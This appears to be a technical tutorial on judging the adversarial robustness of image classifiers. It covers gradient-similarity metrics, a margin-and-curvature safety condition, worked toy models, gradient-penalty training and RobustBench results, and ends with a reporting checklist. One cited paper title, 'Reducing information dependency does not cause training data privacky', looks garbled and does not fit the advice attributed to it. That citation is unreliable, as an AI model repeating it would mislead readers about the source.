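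A network with a high FGSM–PGD cosine may still be easy to fool, even though the high value suggests that the two attacks agree. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a network trained with a strong penalty on the derivatives of its scores had a cosine of 0.67 and 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. One of the published defences had a slightly lower cosine, 0.65, but 56.5% accuracy.

A network can also collapse while its gradient similarity stays high. Pan compared two failed networks, each with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on the test set. The cosine was 0.055 for one, which would have revealed the failure. For the other it was 0.854, and accuracy was 59.2% under PGD on the validation images but 25.6% under a longer PGD attack on the test images. Pan believes the second network had memorised the validation distribution. Measuring the cosine on the test images as well would show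 whether the gradients were misleading there or the validation images had stopped being representative.

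## What to measure beside gradient similarity

Whether a small change can fool a classifier depends on the size of the margin and how fast it falls as the input moves. Cosine and norm difference compare the gradients at two points, so they describe how the slope changes between those points. They don't measure the margin or the slope at the starting point.

### A condition for a safe prediction

Suppose a two-class classifier has margin m(x) at an image x, and an attacker can change x by an L2 distance of at most e. If the margin's gradient ∇m were constant, the worst change would point opposite the gradient and lower the margin by e‖∇m(x)‖.

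The gradient usually changes along the way. Let K be a curvature bound, meaning that moving the input by a distance d changes ∇m by at most Kd. The margin can then fall faster than the starting gradient predicts, by at most Kd per unit of distance. This excess grows evenly from 0 to Ke over the whole change, so it averages ½Ke and adds at most ½Ke² to the fall. Therefore

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − e‖∇m(x)‖ − ½Ke²

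and the prediction is safe at size e if

m(x) > e‖∇m(x)‖ + ½Ke²

K has to be valid everywhere within distance e of the image. With more than two classes, the condition has to hold for each wrong class, with m as the correct class's score minus that class's score. The condition applies to the classifier itself, while the bounds behind CURE combine similar quantities but apply to a quadratic model of the loss.

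The norm difference between two margin gradients, divided by the distance between the points, is a lower bound on K. It therefore gives information only about the curvature term in the condition, ½Ke². The cosine doesn't give the size of any term.

For an L-infinity attack, the slope term becomes e times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The curvature term also grows, to ½Kne², because changing n pixel values by e each is an L2 change of e√n. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072, so even modest curvature can prevent the condition from holding.

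### A linear classifier with perfect similarity

A linear two-class classifier for CIFAR-10 images might compute its margin with 3,072 weights, each 1 or −1. On an image where the margin is 10, it gives the correct class a probability of 99.995%. The gradient's direction is the same everywhere, so LIGS is exactly 1, and the norm difference of the margin gradient is 0 because that gradient is constant.

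An L-infinity attacker who moves every pixel value by e against the sign of its weight lowers the margin by 3,072e. The margin reaches zero when e is 10/3,072, so a change of 0.0033 fools the classifier. This is less than 1/255, or 0.0039, the smallest step an ordinary image file can represent.

The noise used to compute LIGS does not reveal the problem. Its default standard deviation of 0.01 is three times the size of the successful attack, but the effects of the noise on the 3,072 input values mostly cancel, so the margin typically changes by only about 0.55. The loss gradient does not reveal the problem either, because its length is only 0.0025 at the image and its norm difference at a typical neighbour is between 0.001 and 0.002.

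The safety condition reveals the problem. K is 0 and the margin gradient's length is √3,072, or 55.4, so the L2 distance to a mistake is 10/55.4, or 0.18. Benz and colleagues used an L2 attack of size 0.25, which would succeed here.

### Two models that both measures rank wrongly

A classifier with low similarity can also be the safer one. Suppose an input has two values, x and y, and two models have these margins:

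- Model A: 10x − 4.5
- Model B: x + 0.05 sin(40y)

Both models have a margin of 0.5 at (0.5, 0). Model A is a steep plane, while Model B is a gentle slope with ripples in the y direction that are only 0.05 high.

The gradient of A is (10, 0) everywhere. The gradient of B is (1, 2 cos(40y)), which is (1, 2) at the starting point and (1, −2) half a ripple away, at y = 0.0785. The cosine between B's two gradients is (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6, and the norm difference is 4.

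| Quantity at (0.5, 0) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the gradient at y = 0.0785 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Gradient norm difference | 0 | 4 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin gradient length | 10 | 2.24 |
| Lowest margin within distance 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.36 |
| Smallest change that fools the model | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Both similarity measures favour model A, but an attacker can fool A by moving x by 0.05. No attack within distance 0.1 can fool B, because x can fall only to 0.4 and the ripple can subtract at most 0.05, which leaves a margin of at least 0.35. The wrong ranking isn't due to the choice of neighbour, since B's cosine is still only about 0.11 when averaged over neighbours drawn uniformly from a box of size 0.1.

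Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient gives 0.05 for A and 0.22 for B, which ranks them correctly. This ratio is the distance to a mistake if the gradient stays constant. Computing it doesn't require a neighbouring point, and it doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

The safety condition is exact for A because K is 0. For B, the second derivative in the y direction reaches 80, so K is 80. At size 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.11 + 0.10, or 0.21. This is below the margin of 0.5, so B is provably safe at that size. At size 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.22 + 0.40, or 0.62, so the condition fails even though B is still safe.

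The condition is therefore conservative. It covers the case where the gradient keeps steepening at the fastest rate over the whole distance, whereas B's ripples soon turn back up. Meeting the condition proves safety, but there may be no adversarial example even when it isn't met.

### Bounds for real networks

K is hard to find for a real network. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives an upper bound on K from the network's weights and uses it to certify predictions. Its certificate is tighter than the condition above. It adds to the margin a multiple of the squared distance, just large enough to cancel the worst possible curvature, so that a computer can reliably solve the search for the nearest mistake.

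The curvature bound multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices, so it loosens quickly with depth. Singla and Feizi tested normally trained sigmoid networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against L2 perturbations of size 0.5. They could certify 54% of the tested images for a two-layer network and none for networks with three or four layers, although all three networks were over 98% accurate. Penalising the bound during training raised the certified share to between 84% and 90% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

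These are small, fully connected networks, and the general method doesn't apply to ReLU networks, whose gradients jump. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second problem with two bounds that need no second derivatives. Let L be the greatest length of the margin gradient at any input. The margin can't fall faster than L per unit of distance, so

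distance to a mistake ≥ m(x) / L

The other bound uses ω(e), the most by which the margin can fall below its linear prediction over a change of size e. A prediction is safe at size e if

m(x) ≥ e‖∇m(x)‖ + ω(e)

This is the safety condition with ω(e) in place of ½Ke². Both bounds certify model B at 0.1. Its gradient is never longer than 2.24, so the smallest successful change is at least 0.22. Model B's ω(0.1) is 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the curvature term, which brings the right-hand side down to 0.48.

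On real networks, L and ω are hard to compute, so Finlay and Oberman estimate them with CLEVER's sampling method. The resulting bounds are no longer guaranteed. For one CIFAR-10 network, the estimated bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%. The bound based on L was too loose to be useful for L-infinity attacks.

A value of K estimated from sampled norm differences has the same weakness. Using it in the safety condition gives a useful diagnostic, but a certificate requires a proven bound on K.

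### Evidence that gradient length matters

Finlay and Oberman's conditions for robustness are a large margin, a short gradient and a small linearisation error. Ordinary training already enlarges the margin, so they added a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. They estimate that length by moving the image a distance of 0.01 along the gradient and dividing the change in loss by 0.01. This avoids double backpropagation. The estimate also includes the linearisation error over that step, so the penalty discourages curvature too.

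The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with margins computed from probabilities instead of scores. The last column gives the average size of the smallest L2 change that any of their attacks found.

| Training | Error without an attack | Mean margin gradient length | Estimated ω(0.5) | Mean distance to a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.4% | 3.05 | 1.80 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.2% | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
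| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.3% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Weaker gradient penalty | 8.0% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Stronger gradient penalty | 20.3% | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Networks with shorter gradients almost always have larger distances. But the linearisation error shrinks with the gradient, so we can't tell from these networks which of the two matters more. The comparison also favours the penalty because it targeted L2 attacks, while the adversarially trained networks were trained against L-infinity attacks. Under an L-infinity attack of 8/255, the best penalised network had an error rate of 58.7%, compared with 46.0% for a network adversarially trained against attacks of that size.

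*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* provides stronger evidence, because it covers ImageNet and uses AutoAttack. Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz, Tongzhou Wang and Antonio Torralba trained a Swin-B transformer without any attacked images, penalizing the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries. To first order, this sum determines how much an L-infinity attack of a given size can increase the loss.

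| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At an attack size of 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, then the leading method, in 63% of the computing time. The difference between the two networks grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. This pattern would follow from the safety condition if the penalised network curves more, because the slope term grows in proportion to the attack size and the curvature term grows with the square of the attack size. However, the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, and training it at a smaller size might have widened the difference at that size.

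The 92% figure is relative to a network of the same design in 2024. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust accuracies of published ImageNet models range from 26% to 64% at 4/255, so the penalised network now reaches about four fifths of the best result.

### Smooth activations

Earlier gradient penalties had worked poorly on ImageNet, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* attributes much of that poor performance to ReLU. To test this, the paper replaced the ReLU units of a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, two similar functions without a sharp corner, and trained each version in both ways. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack at 4/255.

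| Activation | Gradient penalty, no attack | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by one or two points under adversarial training and by more than 23 points under the gradient penalty. The ReLU network could not learn the task under the penalty. According to the paper, this is because training has to differentiate the gradient itself, which is discontinuous in a ReLU network, so gradient descent may fail to reduce the penalty.

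Finlay and Oberman nevertheless got useful results from ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, possibly because their estimate compares the loss at two points and so can detect a change of slope at a boundary between linear regions. An exact gradient describes only the region that contains the image. The two experiments also differ in dataset and penalty strength, so this is a guess.

### When a short gradient misleads

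A small gradient is not evidence of robustness if the margin is equally small, as it is when every score shrinks by the same factor. Finlay and Oberman describe a defence with this flaw. It raises the softmax temperature, which pushes all the probabilities towards equality and shrinks both the gradients and the margin that an attacker has to overcome.

The loss gradient can also be small because the classifier is very confident. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* tested a normally trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and ten-step PGD failed on only 0.25% of them. On those images, the L1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so PGD had probably failed because the gradient was nearly zero, not because the network was robust on those images. This is another reason to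 report the margin gradient instead.

Even a correct measurement at the original image can miss what happens farther away, so it is worth measuring gradients at attacked images too. At the original images, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks had loss gradients with the same mean L2 length (0.31) and nearly the same normalised curvature (2.15 and 2.17), yet their robust accuracy differed by 4.5 points. Away from the original images, the penalised network had the larger linearity error between randomly perturbed copies of an image. Its gradient also lengthened faster and its curvature rose more when the researchers moved images towards their attacked versions.

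Gradient direction has some influence of its own on robustness. In the same paper, training a Swin-B network so that the gradient of a class score pointed along the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's length, raised robust accuracy from 0% to 35.0%. This alignment is between a gradient and an image rather than between two gradients, and training may have shortened the gradients indirectly. Still, the result is a reason not to treat gradient length as the only cause of robustness.

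### Strong attacks in 2025 and 2026

None of these measurements replaces an attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, is based on AutoAttack. In April 2026 its best CIFAR-10 network had 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The network from the GradAlign paper had 43.93%, which is between the AutoAttack results for CURE and LLR. The leading network is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the training methods. A network trained by regularising its Jacobian, the matrix of its score derivatives, had only 0.26%, which shows that controlling derivatives doesn't guarantee robustness.

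The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each network. For most networks this is the AutoAttack result or very close to it. The exceptions tend to contain unusual components:

- MeanSparse adds an operation that makes a trained network's internal features sparser. AutoAttack gave 75.28%, but an attack that replaced this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients gave 73.10%.
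- A network with a block based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding perturbations computed on the ordinary network it was built from lowered this to 64.20%.
- A network that keeps only its most active units fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the evaluators ran the gradient-free part of AutoAttack 30 times.

RobustBench shows the same contrast on CIFAR-100. The MALT attack lowered the leading network only from 42.67% to 42.66%, while an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the second network from 44.78% to 42.25%. Citing the wrong column can change a ranking. For example, *VanillaBench* calls the CIFAR-10 MeanSparse network the most robust, at 75.28%, but the network's lowest known result puts it second.

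*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacky* repeats the established advice to adapt attacks to the defence, use several kinds of attack and check that they have converged. For the penalised Swin-B, doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, which is good evidence that more steps of the same kind wouldn't help.

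The settings matter because many researchers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, uses a quarter of the test images and runs 40 steps instead of 100. Its results are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Shortening the test does little harm when every network gets the same version, but it can reverse a close comparison with a published figure.

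Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to testing at a single attack size. They look for the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification, so one set of attacks gives robust accuracy at every size. When they varied the size of L2 attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved by at least five places in the ranking. Rankings also depend on the norm used to limit the attack, and one CIFAR-10 network ranked first against L-infinity attacks but 16th against L2 attacks.

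They also tested an ImageNet network from the gradient-penalty paper on 1,000 images. At an L-infinity limit of 4/255, its accuracy was 53.9% under AutoAttack and 54.1% under their attacks. At an L2 limit of 3, its accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack but only 15.5% under their attacks, so AutoAttack overestimated its robustness by almost five points. Another network was nearly nine points less robust than this one at 4/255 but more robust at larger L-infinity limits. A penalty on the gradient at the original image might well produce that pattern, since it controls the loss best near that image.

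*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a way to choose among gradient-based attacks. It gives every attack the same number of passes through the network, then compares the perturbations each one finds with the smallest that any tested attack found. This method does not fully replace AutoAttack. Misleading gradients could make all of these attacks fail, so an evaluation still needs AutoAttack's gradient-free search.

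### Reporting checklist

A report that uses gradient similarity should include the following:

1. The network, its accuracy without an attack, the number of images, and whether they include misclassified ones.
2. The pixel scale, the numerical precision, and confirmation that the network was in evaluation mode.
3. How the neighbours were drawn, their size in both L2 and L-infinity terms, and the number per image.
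4. Whether the gradients are those of the loss or of a difference between two scores, and which label or pair of classes they use.
5. The mean cosine, its spread across images, and the number of zero gradients left out.
6. The relative gradient difference.
7. The margin and the length of its gradient, with the sum of absolute values for L-infinity attacks and the Euclidean length for L2 attacks. The ratio of margin to length should appear as a distribution over images, not just an average.
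8. The same gradient measurements at attacked images.
9. Robust accuracy under full AutoAttack at several sizes, with any change to its settings.
10. An attack adapted to the defence, if the network contains random, non-differentiable or otherwise unusual parts.
11. The variation between training runs. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

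### Reading the measurements together

The table applies when the evaluator has compared the network with a robust network of the same design, after putting their scores on the same scale. "Long" and "short" describe the margin's gradient.

| Cosine | Gradient | Margin | Robust accuracy | Likely explanation and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short | Large | High | The measurements agree. Test larger attacks and other norms. |
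| High | Long | Large | Low | The classifier is nearly linear but steep, like model A. |
| High | Short | Small | Low | The scores hardly respond to the input, as in an untrained network. |
| High | Short | Large | Low | The loss probably changes beyond the neighbours tested. Measure gradients at attacked images. |
| Low | Short | Large | High | The gradient turns but is too short to do much harm, like model B. Confirm with a gradient-free attack. |
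| Low | Long | Large | High | The attack may be failing. Adapt it to the network and add random starts. |
| Low | Long | Small or large | Low | The network is vulnerable. The cosine can't show whether it never had a defence or lost one during training. |
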